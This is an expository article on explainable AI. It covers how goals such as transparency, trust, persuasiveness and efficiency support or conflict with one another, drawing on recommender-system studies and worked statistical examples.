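# How the Goals of AI Explanations Support or Conflict With One Another: Transparency, Trust and Other Aims

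## What are explanations of AI systems meant to achieve?

An explanation of an AI system's output is information that accompanies the output and helps a person make sense of it. For example, a streaming service may say why it recommended a film, and a program for doctors may show the findings behind a diagnosis. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that develops and tests such explanations. An explanation goal is the effect that a designer intends an explanation to have on the person who receives it. Designers may want people to see how the system works, trust it, decide well or quickly, buy something, or notice a mistake. One explanation often has several goals, which can support or conflict with one another.

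### How expert systems came to explain themselves

Computer-generated explanations go back to the expert systems of the 1970s, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. Stanford University's MYCIN advised physicians on infections and the drugs to treat them. Its medical knowledge consisted largely of if-then rules. For example, if an organism is a gram-negative coccus, then it is probably *Neisseria*.

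MYCIN's first explanation feature was meant to help programmers find errors. Buchanan and Shortliffe recount in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* (1984) that Shortliffe added a command called RULE, which displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team soon realised that showing the rule in English would partly explain to a physician why MYCIN was asking a question, so they built a translator. Randall Davis later turned RULE into a command called WHY and added another called HOW.

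*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977, revised 1984) reproduces a session in which MYCIN asks a physician whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the physician types WHY, the program prints its current goal, which is to find the category of the organism, then three facts it has already established, and then the rule that needs the physician's answer. A second WHY moves up to the next goal, which is to identify the organism. HOW moves down to the evidence. When the physician asks how MYCIN established the result of the gram stain, it replies "You said so," meaning that the physician had entered the result.

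Buchanan and Shortliffe came to see understanding as only one of five overlapping reasons for an explanation facility, along with debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Physicians are morally and legally responsible for a treatment, so they need to understand the program's advice and sometimes need persuading that it is sound. In a survey of 200 physicians, good explanations were the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program. But different purposes could require different explanations. A printed rule was enough for a programmer looking for a faulty rule, but not for a student, because MYCIN held no record of the medical mechanisms that made its rules true.

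### The seven goals

The list of purposes that researchers use most comes from work on recommender systems, which suggest films, books or other products. Tintarev and Masthoff's *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* (2012) defines seven aims. Balog and Radlinski's *Measuring Recommendation Explanation Quality* (2020) calls them the canonical categorization in the field.

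Suppose a streaming service recommends *Arrival*, a 2016 film about a linguist who has to communicate with aliens. The service chose it by collaborative filtering, which means it found people whose past ratings resemble the user's and picked a film they liked. Here is an invented explanation for each goal.

| Goal | Intended effect | Explanation of the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Show how the system works | "People whose ratings resemble yours gave this film 4.5 stars on average. We rank films by that average." |
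| Scrutability | Let users tell the system that it is wrong | "We used your five-star rating of *Solaris*. If that rating no longer fits your taste, remove it here." |
| Trust | Increase users' confidence in the system | "You liked 17 of the last 20 films we suggested." |
| Effectiveness | Help users make good decisions | "Thoughtful science fiction with little action. You may like the ideas and find the pace slow." |
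| Persuasiveness | Convince users to try or buy | "Eight Oscar nominations. Don't miss it!" |
| Efficiency | Help users decide faster | "Science fiction, slow, 116 minutes." |
| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more pleasant to use | "Tonight: aliens who write in circles. Popcorn advised." |

Effectiveness and persuasiveness are easy to confuse. An explanation of a film recommendation is persuasive if it gets the user to watch the film, whereas it is effective if the user watches the film and enjoys it, or skips a film that would have bored them.

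The goals of real explanations are less obvious than those of the invented ones. Balog and Radlinski asked crowd workers to recommend films to particular people and to explain each choice with one of the seven goals in mind. Other workers then voted for the best texts. A winning text for scrutability calls *Moneyball* an "awesome movie" for someone who likes feel-good films, which reads more like a sales pitch than an invitation to correct anything. A text can miss its writer's goal, and its wording may give little hint of what that goal was.

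Explanations can have goals beyond these seven. In *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations*, Nunes and Jannach (2020) restored education and debugging to the list when they classified 190 studies that proposed a technique or tool for explaining advice. Transparency was the most common purpose, followed by effectiveness. In 124 of the studies the researchers pursued a single purpose, and in 21 Nunes and Jannach found no sentence indicating any purpose. Scrutability was rare, and in *Explanations and User Control in Recommender Systems* (2019), Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes counted only seven works on it among more than 200.

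### Explanation and justification

The word "explanation" in its broad sense covers everything in the table, but in its narrow sense it means an account of how the system produced its output. A justification is a reason why the user might like the item, whether or not that reason affected the system's choice. Tintarev and Masthoff give the example "It is a funny comedy". This may help someone decide, even if the system never considered genre and used only other people's ratings. They contrast it with Amazon's label "Customers Who Bought This Item Also Bought", which reveals some of the data and reasoning behind a suggestion.

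MYCIN's answers were explanations in the narrow sense, because the program printed the rules it was using. Many later systems have no such rules to print. Matrix factorization, a common technique in recommender systems, represents each user and each film as a row of learned numbers with no obvious meaning. Jannach and colleagues describe two ways of explaining recommendations from such models. White-box methods extract information from the model that made the recommendation, while black-box methods ignore that model and build a plausible reason from other data. For instance, a shop might find a "customers who bought" pattern in its sales records and use it to explain a recommendation that the system had made in a different way.

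Researchers call an explanation faithful when it accurately reflects what produced the output, and plausible when it seems convincing to a person. A justification only needs to be plausible. It can still be true and useful, since *Arrival* really is slow science fiction and the user may be glad to know it. But it becomes a problem when the user mistakes it for an account of how the system produced the output.

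Language models make this confusion more likely because they can write a fluent reason for almost any recommendation. *FIRE* (2025), a paper on faithful recommendation explanations, gives examples from Tripadvisor, Amazon and Yelp data in which generated explanations offered vague sentiment or generic praise instead of the model's actual reasons. The survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes explanations that communicate a recommendation to users from research that exposes the model's own mechanism for analysis and debugging.

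### Three levels of objectives

Tintarev and Masthoff present their aims in a flat list, which suggests that a designer can choose any of them in the same way. Nunes and Jannach instead arrange objectives on three levels.

- **Stakeholder goals** are the results that someone with an interest in the system wants from it. People might accept more of its suggestions, go on using it, learn about the subject, or make better decisions because they can detect its flaws.
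- **User-perceived qualities** are impressions that users form of the system. They include trust, confidence in one's decisions, usefulness, ease of use, enjoyment, scrutability and perceived transparency.
- **Explanation purposes** concern the information in the explanation itself. Nunes and Jannach place transparency, effectiveness, efficiency and persuasiveness here.

Each level serves the one above it. For example, a company that hopes to keep its customers for years may need them to feel confident about their choices, so it may write explanations that help them judge whether a product suits them.

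Transparency is on the lowest level because a designer can put it directly into an explanation by describing how the system reached its output. A designer can influence trust only indirectly, because a user's trust also depends on the quality of the advice and on the user's expertise and personality. Finding out whether transparency produces trust therefore requires evidence about users.

The scheme leaves some definitions open. Nunes and Jannach consider an explanation effective if it provides the information a user needs to assess a suggestion. Tintarev and Masthoff define effectiveness by whether the explanation helps the user make a good decision. An explanation that nobody reads could therefore meet the first definition but not the second.

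Perceived transparency, the middle level, is the user's impression that the system has shown how it works. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) shows in an experiment that this impression can be wrong. A program generated recommendations by tracing paths through a network of users, films, actors and genres. A language model then explained the recommendations, and the researchers varied the information in its instructions. The 216 participants rated explanations from five versions of the instructions on six qualities, including transparency and persuasiveness, from 1 to 5.

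Only one of the five versions gave the model the actual path behind the recommendation, and its explanations received the lowest average rating, 3.12. The highest, 3.63, went to a version with no information about the user's tastes or the recommender, only instructions that the reader was a layperson and that the explanation should make the system more transparent. Without facts about the user, the model tended to invent a viewing history or a favourite genre. Length may explain part of the difference in ratings, since the path-based explanations averaged a single sentence and people rated longer texts higher. The other four versions also scored close together. But people rated transparency higher when the instructions named it as the goal, although neither version that did so contained anything true about how the recommender worked.

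An earlier experiment with a nutrition app, described in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), suggests the same thing. Placebic explanations, which are phrased as reasons but give no information, raised perceived trust and understandability about as much as real ones.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when it could let them down. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) follows earlier research on automation in treating trust as an attitude that matters when a person faces uncertainty and has something to lose. Trustworthiness is the set of qualities in a system that justify depending on it. The survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) points out that people may not trust a trustworthy system and may trust one that does not deserve it. Reliance is the behaviour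 of acting on a system's output. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

Suppose a program classifies 100 skin marks as harmless or dangerous and gets 90 of them right. That accuracy is part of its trustworthiness. Two doctors report on a questionnaire that they trust it. The first accepts all 100 verdicts, including the 10 wrong ones. The second accepts 85 right verdicts and 2 wrong ones, and overrides 5 right verdicts and 8 wrong ones. The second doctor relies on the program less but more appropriately, and finishes with 93 correct classifications, compared with the first doctor's 90.

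A third doctor might distrust the program but still accept every result because she has too many patients to check each one. Scharowski and colleagues note that reliance depends on factors besides trust, including workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task. They also cite an experiment in which people rated some automated decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. Questionnaires about trust are therefore weak evidence of whether people will rely on a system.

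These distinctions also reveal a gap in the list of seven goals. Tintarev and Masthoff define the goal of trust as an increase in users' confidence, so a company could achieve it by making users confident in a poor system. The XAI programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, instead aimed to help people "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems, as quoted by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) likewise recommends explanations that help users understand when to accept a system's decisions and when to override them. If a system is often wrong, a good explanation by that standard should make people trust it less.

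### Whose goals?

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define explainability relative to an audience, because the same details may be clear to one reader and useless to another. Audiences also differ in what they want. When a bank uses a program to score loan applications, the company that provides the program wants banks to accept it and keep using it. The loan officer wants to make sound decisions quickly. The applicant, who may never see the program, wants to know why a loan was refused and how to challenge a mistake. An auditor needs a record complete enough to check whether the bank followed the law.

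Earlier work did not always distinguish between these parties. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) counted everyone involved in a process affected by an AI system as a user of that system. That works for film recommendations, where the person who reads the explanation also watches the film, but it works badly for loans, where the person who reads the explanation may not be the applicant. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) uses a later scheme with separate groups for developers, users, deployers and affected parties, and compares it with the legal roles in the European Union's AI Act.

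Providers have a commercial interest in some of the goals. Jannach and colleagues note that an online seller may want explanations to persuade customers to buy particular products, or to build the trust that keeps them loyal. The customer may want to avoid a bad purchase. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes how regulators and auditors may require a degree of formality and accountability that conflicts with the simplicity end users want and with managers' need to build trust.

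## How can pursuing one goal help or hurt another?

An auditor and an end user may need different explanations because they have different jobs, but goals can also conflict when one person wants several things from the same explanation. Tintarev and Masthoff describe some goals as complementary. Effectiveness, which means helping people make good choices, may increase their trust in the service. Other goals are contradictory, as when a persuasive explanation lowers effectiveness by leading people to choose a bad film. The relation can also be unclear. Transparency may raise or lower trust, depending on how confident people are in the workings they see.

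To predict how pursuing one goal will affect another, a designer needs to know how the two are connected. Five main mechanisms can connect them, and a single explanation can involve more than one.

### One goal as a step towards another

Achieving one goal can help achieve another. In some studies Nunes and Jannach reviewed, researchers designed explanations to provide transparency, which they expected to lead to trust.

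Explanations that help people understand a system can sometimes also strengthen their trust in it. In *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*, Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) showed more than 200 people examples of a system's behaviour with different explanations, then tested their understanding. Explanations of why the system had acted as it did improved both understanding and feelings of trust. Explanations of why it had not acted in some other way led to lower understanding, although people still performed adequately.

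Transparency can also make an explanation more persuasive. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), participants responding to a program that identifies fake reviews found explanations in sentences clearer and more convincing than highlighting. The paper calls this "persuasive transparency". The evidence is participants' comments, which cannot show whether they were right to be convinced.

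Transparency does not always lead to trust. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) gives two reasons: people may not understand the explanation, or it may reveal behaviour they dislike. Miller, in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), suggests that a simple explanation may build more trust than one that gives the most likely causes, because people are more likely to understand and accept it. A designer who wants trust may therefore have a reason to omit some true information.

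### Competition for space, time and attention

Goals may conflict because an explanation has to be short. Tintarev and Masthoff point out that a phone screen has no room for every feature of a film, and that reading about them all would slow the user's decision. If the designer adds a sentence about how the system works, the designer must cut something else or the user must read for longer.

Longer explanations can slow people down and leave them less satisfied. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes a 2018 experiment by Narayanan and colleagues with 100 participants. Participants took longer to respond and were less satisfied when explanations were larger, with more separate ideas and more repetition of variables. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), participants valued detail for its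 transparency, but too much text or too many numbers tired and confused them.

An explanation can also distract people from what they most need to notice. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. The model used either two or eight features of the apartment. Some people saw the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions.

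In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so in that sense the explanation made the model transparent. The experiment also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced much too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. But people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

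Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had overloaded people with information and made them overlook the strange layout. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a note that pointed out unusual apartments. Among participants who saw the note, the difference between those who saw the formula and those who didn't essentially disappeared. This suggests that transparency and error detection conflicted because of how the screen directed attention, and that a designer could reduce the conflict without hiding the formula.

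### Goals that need different content

Some goals would conflict even if people had unlimited time to read. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017) distinguishes descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as possible, from persuasive explanations, which balance accuracy with being convincing. It classifies explanations designed for trust or understanding as persuasive, because both goals depend on how people think and what they prefer. On this view, a designer who simplifies an explanation to help people follow it gives up some accuracy.

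Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024) show in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* that such conflicts can be mathematical. They study explanations that score each feature by its effect on the output. By one definition, an explanation is faithful if its scores match how the output responds to small changes in each feature. A robust explanation gives similar scores to similar cases.

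Suppose a model adds $2,000 per extra square metre for an apartment of about 40 square metres, and $4,000 for one of about 50. A faithful explanation gives these two figures, but a perfectly robust one has to give the same figure for both apartments. If that figure were $3,000, it would be wrong by $1,000 for each. Tadesse and colleagues point out that an explanation can be perfectly faithful, robust, smooth and simple only if each feature has the same effect everywhere, as in a linear model.

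The choice matters because people use explanations for different tasks. Tadesse and colleagues cite experiments in which faithful explanations were more helpful for auditing a model and robust ones were more helpful for answering what-if questions. An auditor may need every detail to find a small breach of the rules, while someone predicting the model's behaviour in new cases may need the general trend.

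Content that helps with one goal may leave another unchanged. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Omeiza and colleagues on self-driving vehicles. Some people were told why the vehicle did one thing instead of another, which is called a contrastive explanation. They understood the vehicle about as well as people who received ordinary "why" explanations, but were better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

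### Effects that depend on the system and the user

An explanation that helps in one situation can make no difference, or do harm, in another. Nunes and Jannach describe a robotics study in which explanations showed people the robot's confidence and sensor data. They improved decisions, transparency and trust when the robot's ability was low, but had no clear effect when it was high. In another study they reviewed, explanations helped people when the system had offered the correct recommendation, but not when it hadn't.

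An explanation's effect on trust also depends on what people already believe about the system. *Towards Improving Trust in Context-Aware Systems by Displaying System Confidence*, by Antifakos, Kern and colleagues, assumes that a system's reliability largely determines how much people trust it. If so, an explanation that reveals how reliable the system is may raise the trust of someone who expected less and lower the trust of someone who expected more.

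Suppose an explanation reveals that a system is right 70% of the time. Half of its users expected 90%, and the other half expected 50%. Assume that trust changes in proportion to the surprise:

change in trust = *k* × (revealed reliability − expected reliability)

Here *k* is a positive number that measures how strongly people react to each percentage point. Trust changes by −20*k* for users who expected 90% and by +20*k* for users who expected 50%, so the average change is zero. Researchers who looked only at the average would conclude that the explanation had no effect on trust, even though it changed every user's trust.

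The result also depends on who takes part. The average change would be −10*k* if three quarters of the users had expected 90%, but +10*k* if only a quarter had. Two teams could therefore test the same explanation of the same system without making any mistakes and still reach opposite conclusions.

The average also doesn't show that users' estimates improved. Before the explanation, every user's estimate of the system's reliability was wrong by 20 percentage points, and afterwards every estimate was correct. The explanation would have met a company's goal of having people trust the system as much as it deserved, but not a goal of increasing trust overall.

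People's actual reactions may be less regular than this formula. *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment by Kizilcec in which explanations affected perceived fairness only when a result violated people's expectations.

### Conflicts between different people's goals

Explanations can also give one party knowledge that another does not want it to have. Langer and colleagues give the example of an automated test for job applicants. If applicants learn how the test works, some may use that knowledge to raise their scores without being better suited to the job. A longer or clearer explanation would only make the test easier to game. The company's own aims may even conflict, since it wants to comply with laws that require transparency and also wants a test that still works.

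Langer and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which they gave participants extra information about an automated system for selecting personnel. The information made the system seem more transparent but reduced acceptance of it. A regulator might welcome that result, while a company that had bought the system might not, so whether the explanation succeeded depends on who is judging it.

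### Three reasons why a relation may be unknown

A relation between two goals may be unknown because nobody has measured it. None of the user studies that Nunes and Jannach analysed looked at scrutability, so they provide no evidence of how it affects the other goals. Tintarev and Masthoff list 19 evaluations of explanations in recommender systems. None covered more than three of the seven goals, so each could cover at most three of the 21 possible pairs. To find out how two goals are related, researchers need to measure both in the same experiment.

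Sometimes researchers measure both goals but do not record a condition that determines whether pursuing one helps or hurts the other. In the 70% example, that condition is what users expected. Repeating the experiment with more people would give a more precise average but would not explain why some users gained trust and others lost it. To explain that, the researchers would have to ask users what they expected before showing them the explanation.

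In other cases, the designer's goal is unknown. Suppose an explanation makes people more satisfied but slower to decide. Even if researchers measure both effects exactly, they cannot say whether the explanation worked without knowing whether its designer wanted satisfaction or speed. The designer has to state the goal, because further experiments on users would not reveal it.

### Defining improvements and trade-offs

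Scoring each explanation on each goal makes the words "complementary" and "contradictory" more precise. Let *A*(*x*) and *B*(*x*) be the scores of explanation *x* on goals *A* and *B*, where higher is better. Suppose a designer replaces explanation *x* with explanation *y*.

- The change is an improvement on both goals if *A*(*y*) > *A*(*x*) and *B*(*y*) > *B*(*x*).
- The change is a trade-off if one score rises and the other falls.
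- The change is a Pareto improvement if no score falls and at least one rises.
- Explanation *x* is Pareto-efficient if no available explanation would be a Pareto improvement on it.

The same definitions work for any number of goals. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) applies the idea of a Pareto improvement, which comes from welfare economics, to explanations that tell people what would have changed an output. The set of all Pareto-efficient options is called the Pareto front.

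Here are invented scores, from 0 to 10, for four explanations of a film recommendation.

| Explanation | Transparency | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Full account of the method | 8 | 2 |
| One sentence with the main reason | 6 | 7 |
| Long, vague paragraph | 3 | 3 |
| Genre label | 1 | 9 |

Replacing the vague paragraph with the single sentence improves both transparency and efficiency. Replacing the single sentence with the full account raises transparency by 2 points but lowers efficiency by 5. Whether the two goals conflict therefore depends on which explanation the designer starts with. A designer can often improve a badly written explanation on several goals at once, but after those improvements are made, gaining on one goal means losing on another.

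The full account, the single sentence and the genre label are all Pareto-efficient, but that does not make them equally good. The genre label scores only 1 for transparency but is efficient because none of the others is as quick to read. The vague paragraph is not Pareto-efficient, and choosing among the other three requires a judgement about how much each goal matters. The answer could also change if somebody wrote a better explanation.

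These scores are usually averages over many people, so an improvement on both goals may still leave some users worse off. In the 70% example, trust fell for half of the users and rose for the rest, so the average change was zero.

### Effects and correlations

The best way to find out whether changing an explanation involves a trade-off is to assign people to different explanations at random, keep everything else the same, and compare the results. In their first experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed everyone the same apartments and the same predictions, and varied only how they presented the model, so they could attribute differences between the groups that saw a model to its presentation.

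Balog and Radlinski report correlations between ratings for the seven goals. These correlations show whether people who give a high rating for one goal also tend to give a high rating for another, not whether pursuing one goal helps or hurts another. Ratings for two goals may be correlated because one goal helps the other, but also because some people give high ratings for everything.

Ratings of two goals can be positively correlated even when changing the explanation improves one and harms the other. Suppose Ann and Ben rate two explanations from 1 to 5. Ann gives the first explanation 4 for transparency and 5 for trust, while Ben, who is harder to please, gives it 1 and 2. Ann gives the second explanation 5 for transparency and 4 for trust, and Ben gives it 2 and 1. Across all four pairs of ratings, transparency and trust have a strong positive correlation of 0.8, which suggests that the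 goals are complementary. Yet for both people, replacing the first explanation with the second raises transparency by one point and lowers trust by one point.

An experiment on nutrition advice suggests that designers may not need to lower people's trust in an AI to help them perform better when it is wrong. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that people who reported more trust in the AI tended to perform worse when its advice was wrong. It also tested designs that made people think harder, for instance by asking them to decide before they saw the advice. These designs improved performance on wrong advice compared with simply showing the explanation. The average trust rating was 3.72 out of 5 with these designs and 3.91 with the simple explanation, a difference that was not statistically significant.

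If a randomised experiment shows that an explanation raises both understanding and trust, researchers still do not know whether people trusted the system because they understood it.

### Do explanations work through understanding?

Langer and colleagues propose that they do. In their model, an explanation reaches its goal in three steps:

1. A method for explaining the system provides information about it.
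2. The information helps a person understand the system.
3. The person's understanding affects whether the goal is met.

The situation influences the second and third steps. For example, someone under time pressure may learn little from an explanation that they would understand if they had more time. If the explanation does not achieve its goal, the designers can use the model to find which step failed and change the explanation accordingly.

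Langer and colleagues also distinguish two parts of meeting a goal: the epistemic part, which is being able to judge whether a system has a quality such as fairness, and the substantial part, which is the system having it. An explanation may help a regulator see that a loan program is unfair, but the program will stay unfair until somebody changes it.

Transparency can reduce people's trust in a system even when it succeeds at informing them. A person who learns when a system tends to fail can better judge how far to trust it, and may then trust it less.

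Each step can fail. In the first, the method may give information that does not reflect the system, as when a language model invents a viewing history to explain a film recommendation. A reader who understands that explanation will still misunderstand the recommender. In the second, technical details that help an expert may confuse a novice or make people wrongly believe they understand. In the third, a person may understand the system well and find that it lacks the quality they hoped for.

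Explanations may affect people without improving their understanding, which is a more serious problem for the model. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people rarely examine each explanation closely, and cite evidence that they instead treat the presence of explanations as a general sign that the system is competent. The results from the nutrition app are consistent with this, since its placebic explanations raised perceived trust without giving any information.

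*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) examines explanations for Bayesian optimisation, a method that searches for good settings by learning from each trial. Participants saw explanations as visuals, rules or ordinary language. All three formats raised the total score on a trust questionnaire, with no significant difference between them. But scores did not rise on the part about understanding and predictability. That part records people's impressions, so a test of what they had learned might have given a different result.

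Langer and colleagues say that researchers can test understanding directly, for example by asking people to predict what the system will do in a new case. If an explanation raises trust but people predict no better than before, their trust has probably grown for some reason other than understanding. The evidence for the model as a whole is still limited. Langer and colleagues collected more than 100 publications that connect explanations with goals such as trust, fairness and safety, and most of these publications did not test the connection empirically.

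## How can interactions between goals be measured?

Balog and Radlinski were the first to measure all seven goals on the same explanations. Their ratings suggest that most of the goals are positively correlated. Later experiments help show how much we can conclude from such ratings.

### Measuring all seven goals at once

Balog and Radlinski asked 240 people what kinds of films they liked and disliked, with three examples of each. Crowd workers then imagined that one of these people was a friend about to take a flight. They chose a film for the friend from a list of 20 and explained the choice in at least 100 characters. Each explanation followed an instruction for one of the seven goals. The 702 workers wrote 7,340 explanations, and other workers voted for the best one for each person and goal.

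Of the original 240 people, 107 gave valid ratings of the winning explanations, in one or both of two designs:

- **Item-wise:** the person saw one film with one explanation. 84 people completed this version.
- **List-wise:** the person saw three films, each with its own explanation, all written for the same goal. 88 people completed this version.

Each person completed the survey for three different goals. For comparison, people also rated a neutral synopsis, a search engine's film description that was not written for any particular person.

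The recipient rated each explanation on all seven goals, whichever goal the writer had been given. Each goal had two statements, rated on four-point scales. For trust, one statement was that the explanation "helps me to trust the recommendation", and the reversed statement was that it "does not seem credible". Balog and Radlinski flipped the answers to the reversed statements and averaged each pair, which cancels out a habit of agreeing with everything. Someone who answers 4 to both trust statements gets (4 + 1) / 2 = 2.5, the middle of the scale.

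The reversed statements also provide a check on reliability. Cronbach's alpha measures how closely answers to questions about the same goal agree, and 1 means perfect agreement. It was 0.86 for persuasiveness, 0.83 for efficiency, 0.81 for effectiveness and satisfaction, 0.80 for transparency, 0.74 for trust and 0.67 for scrutability. These figures exclude people whose paired answers often clashed, and alpha was about 0.07 lower when they were included.

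### Which ratings rose together

Ratings for all seven goals had at least moderate positive correlations with one another. Persuasiveness, trust, satisfaction, effectiveness and efficiency were closely correlated, especially effectiveness and efficiency. Transparency and scrutability were more distinct, both from those five and from each other. Satisfaction was the best single predictor of the other ratings, so Balog and Radlinski suggest that researchers who cannot measure everything should measure satisfaction, transparency and scrutability.

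Some of scrutability's separateness may be noise. Unreliable answers weaken any correlation, roughly according to this formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of *A* × reliability of *B*)

If reliability is measured by alpha, even a perfect relation between scrutability and satisfaction would produce an observed correlation of only √(0.67 × 0.81) = 0.74. The limit for persuasiveness and satisfaction is 0.83. For transparency and satisfaction it is 0.80, so noise is a less convincing explanation for transparency's separateness.

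### Did the texts achieve their goals?

The correlations ignore which goal the writer was pursuing. Balog and Radlinski also compared average scores for texts written for different goals. These are some of the item-wise results, on a scale from 1 to 4:

| Goal given to the writer | Transparency | Scrutability | Trust | Effectiveness | Persuasiveness | Efficiency | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
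| Trust (29 ratings) | 2.90 | 2.81 | 2.76 | 2.64 | 2.64 | 2.69 | 2.67 |
| Effectiveness (26) | 3.37 | 3.13 | 3.25 | 3.12 | 3.27 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Transparency (30) | 3.20 | 3.15 | 3.20 | 3.07 | 3.13 | 3.20 | 3.07 |
| Scrutability (33) | 2.98 | 2.77 | 2.97 | 2.82 | 2.77 | 2.85 | 2.73 |
| None: neutral synopsis (29) | 2.76 | 2.98 | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.12 | 3.05 | 3.00 |

Texts written to raise trust scored lower on trust (2.76) than texts written for effectiveness (3.25). In the full item-wise results, the highest score on every goal went to texts written for a different goal or to the neutral synopsis.

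The instructions may be one reason. Balog and Radlinski had tested two wordings for each goal, and the trust wording that narrowly won did not mention trust. Workers had to write so that their friend would know they had considered the friend's preferences. That is close to asking them to show their reasoning, and the trust texts did score higher on transparency than on anything else.

The neutral synopsis scored 3.24 on trust but only 2.76 on transparency. The low transparency score makes sense because the synopsis described the film without giving a reason it would suit the reader. The high trust score suggests that people can trust a recommendation without being told the reasoning behind it.

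However, the films differed as well as the texts. Workers chose a film and explained it in the same task, so an instruction could have changed which film they chose. Balog and Radlinski paired the neutral synopsis with the film that the most workers had recommended to that person, excluding films already in the survey. The synopsis may therefore have scored well partly because it came with a popular choice.

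The groups were also small. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.7, which is a guess, two groups of 30 would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about half a point. Most differences in the table are smaller than that. Balog and Radlinski compared the best score on each of the seven goals with the other seven scores, which makes 49 comparisons per design. Even if all the texts were equally good, two or three comparisons would be significant at the 5% level by chance, and choosing the best score each time makes false positives more likely.

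In the item-wise design, 20 of the 49 differences were significant, so they are probably not all due to chance. But only 7 were significant in the list-wise design, and some of the ranking changed. Texts written for transparency scored 3.20 on trust when people saw one film. When people saw three, they scored 2.92, significantly below the neutral synopsis. The table is better evidence that writers often miss their goals than that any particular goal helps another.

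### How a positive correlation can hide a conflict

Someone who is delighted with a recommended film may rate the explanation highly for trust, satisfaction and everything else because they like the recommendation as a whole. Psychologists call this a halo effect. Reversed statements do not remove it, because the same person will agree that the explanation helps them trust the recommendation and disagree that it lacks credibility.

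Balog and Radlinski found that explanations of films people liked, or wanted to watch, scored much higher on every goal. They also calculated the correlations separately for films with high and low ratings and found no substantial difference, so the quality of the film is unlikely to fully explain the correlations. But people still liked some films more than others within each group, and splitting the films this way doesn't account for people who rate everything generously.

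Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2025) provide more direct evidence of a halo in *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*. They told participants to rate the explanations, not the films, but interviews showed that many people had judged the two together. Participants who received a recommendation without an explanation answered the same questions, and their average ratings on three groups of goals were still between 4.94 and 5.32 out of 7.

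A halo can hide a conflict between goals, just as the difference between Ann's and Ben's rating habits did. Suppose 400 people each receive a film recommendation. Half of them get an appealing film and half an unappealing one. Within each half, a random 50% also see a sentence about how the system chose the film. Everyone in the same group gives the same ratings:

| Film | Sentence about the method | Perceived transparency | Trust |
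|---|---|---|---|
| Appealing | No | 4 | 4 |
| Appealing | Yes | 5 | 3.5 |
| Unappealing | No | 2 | 2 |
| Unappealing | Yes | 3 | 1.5 |

For both films, the sentence raises perceived transparency by 1 point but lowers trust by half a point, which is a trade-off. Yet transparency and trust have a correlation of 0.76 across all 400 people, because the appealing film raises both ratings by 2 points.

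This arithmetic works for other numbers too. Let *L* be the amount that a person's liking adds to both ratings, and let the sentence change transparency by *a* and trust by *b*. If a random half of the people see the sentence, then

covariance of the two ratings = variance of *L* + *ab*/4

The correlation has the same sign as the covariance. In the example, the variance of *L* is 1, *a* is 1 and *b* is −0.5, so the covariance is 1 − 0.125 = 0.875. It would become negative only if *ab* were below −4, for instance if the sentence raised transparency and lowered trust by more than 2 points each. Explanations rarely have effects that large, so a survey can easily produce positive correlations between goals that conflict.

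### Checking that the questions measure different things

Ratings of two goals may also rise together because the questions are nearly the same. Balog and Radlinski measured effectiveness by asking whether an explanation helps people determine how well they will like a film, and efficiency by asking whether it helps them decide faster if they will like it. Someone who says yes to one will probably say yes to the other.

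Other researchers use the goals' names differently. The survey *Display Content, Display Methods and Evaluation Methods of the HCI* (2025) lists a satisfaction question on whether the explanation helps the user decide if a film suits their mood, which sounds more like effectiveness. In *Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems* (2022), scrutability means that an explanation corresponds exactly to the recommendation, not that a user can correct the system. *Effects of interactivity and presentation on review-based explanations for recommendations* (2021) combines questions on transparency, satisfaction, persuasiveness and confidence into one score for explanation quality. Answers to these questions were consistent, with an alpha of 0.82, but a combined score cannot show whether the goals conflict.

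When trust is measured also matters. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) recommends a trust questionnaire for people who have used a system for some time, and warns against giving it straight after a single explanation. Balog and Radlinski asked about trust at that point, so the answers they collected may reflect first impressions more than trust in a familiar system.

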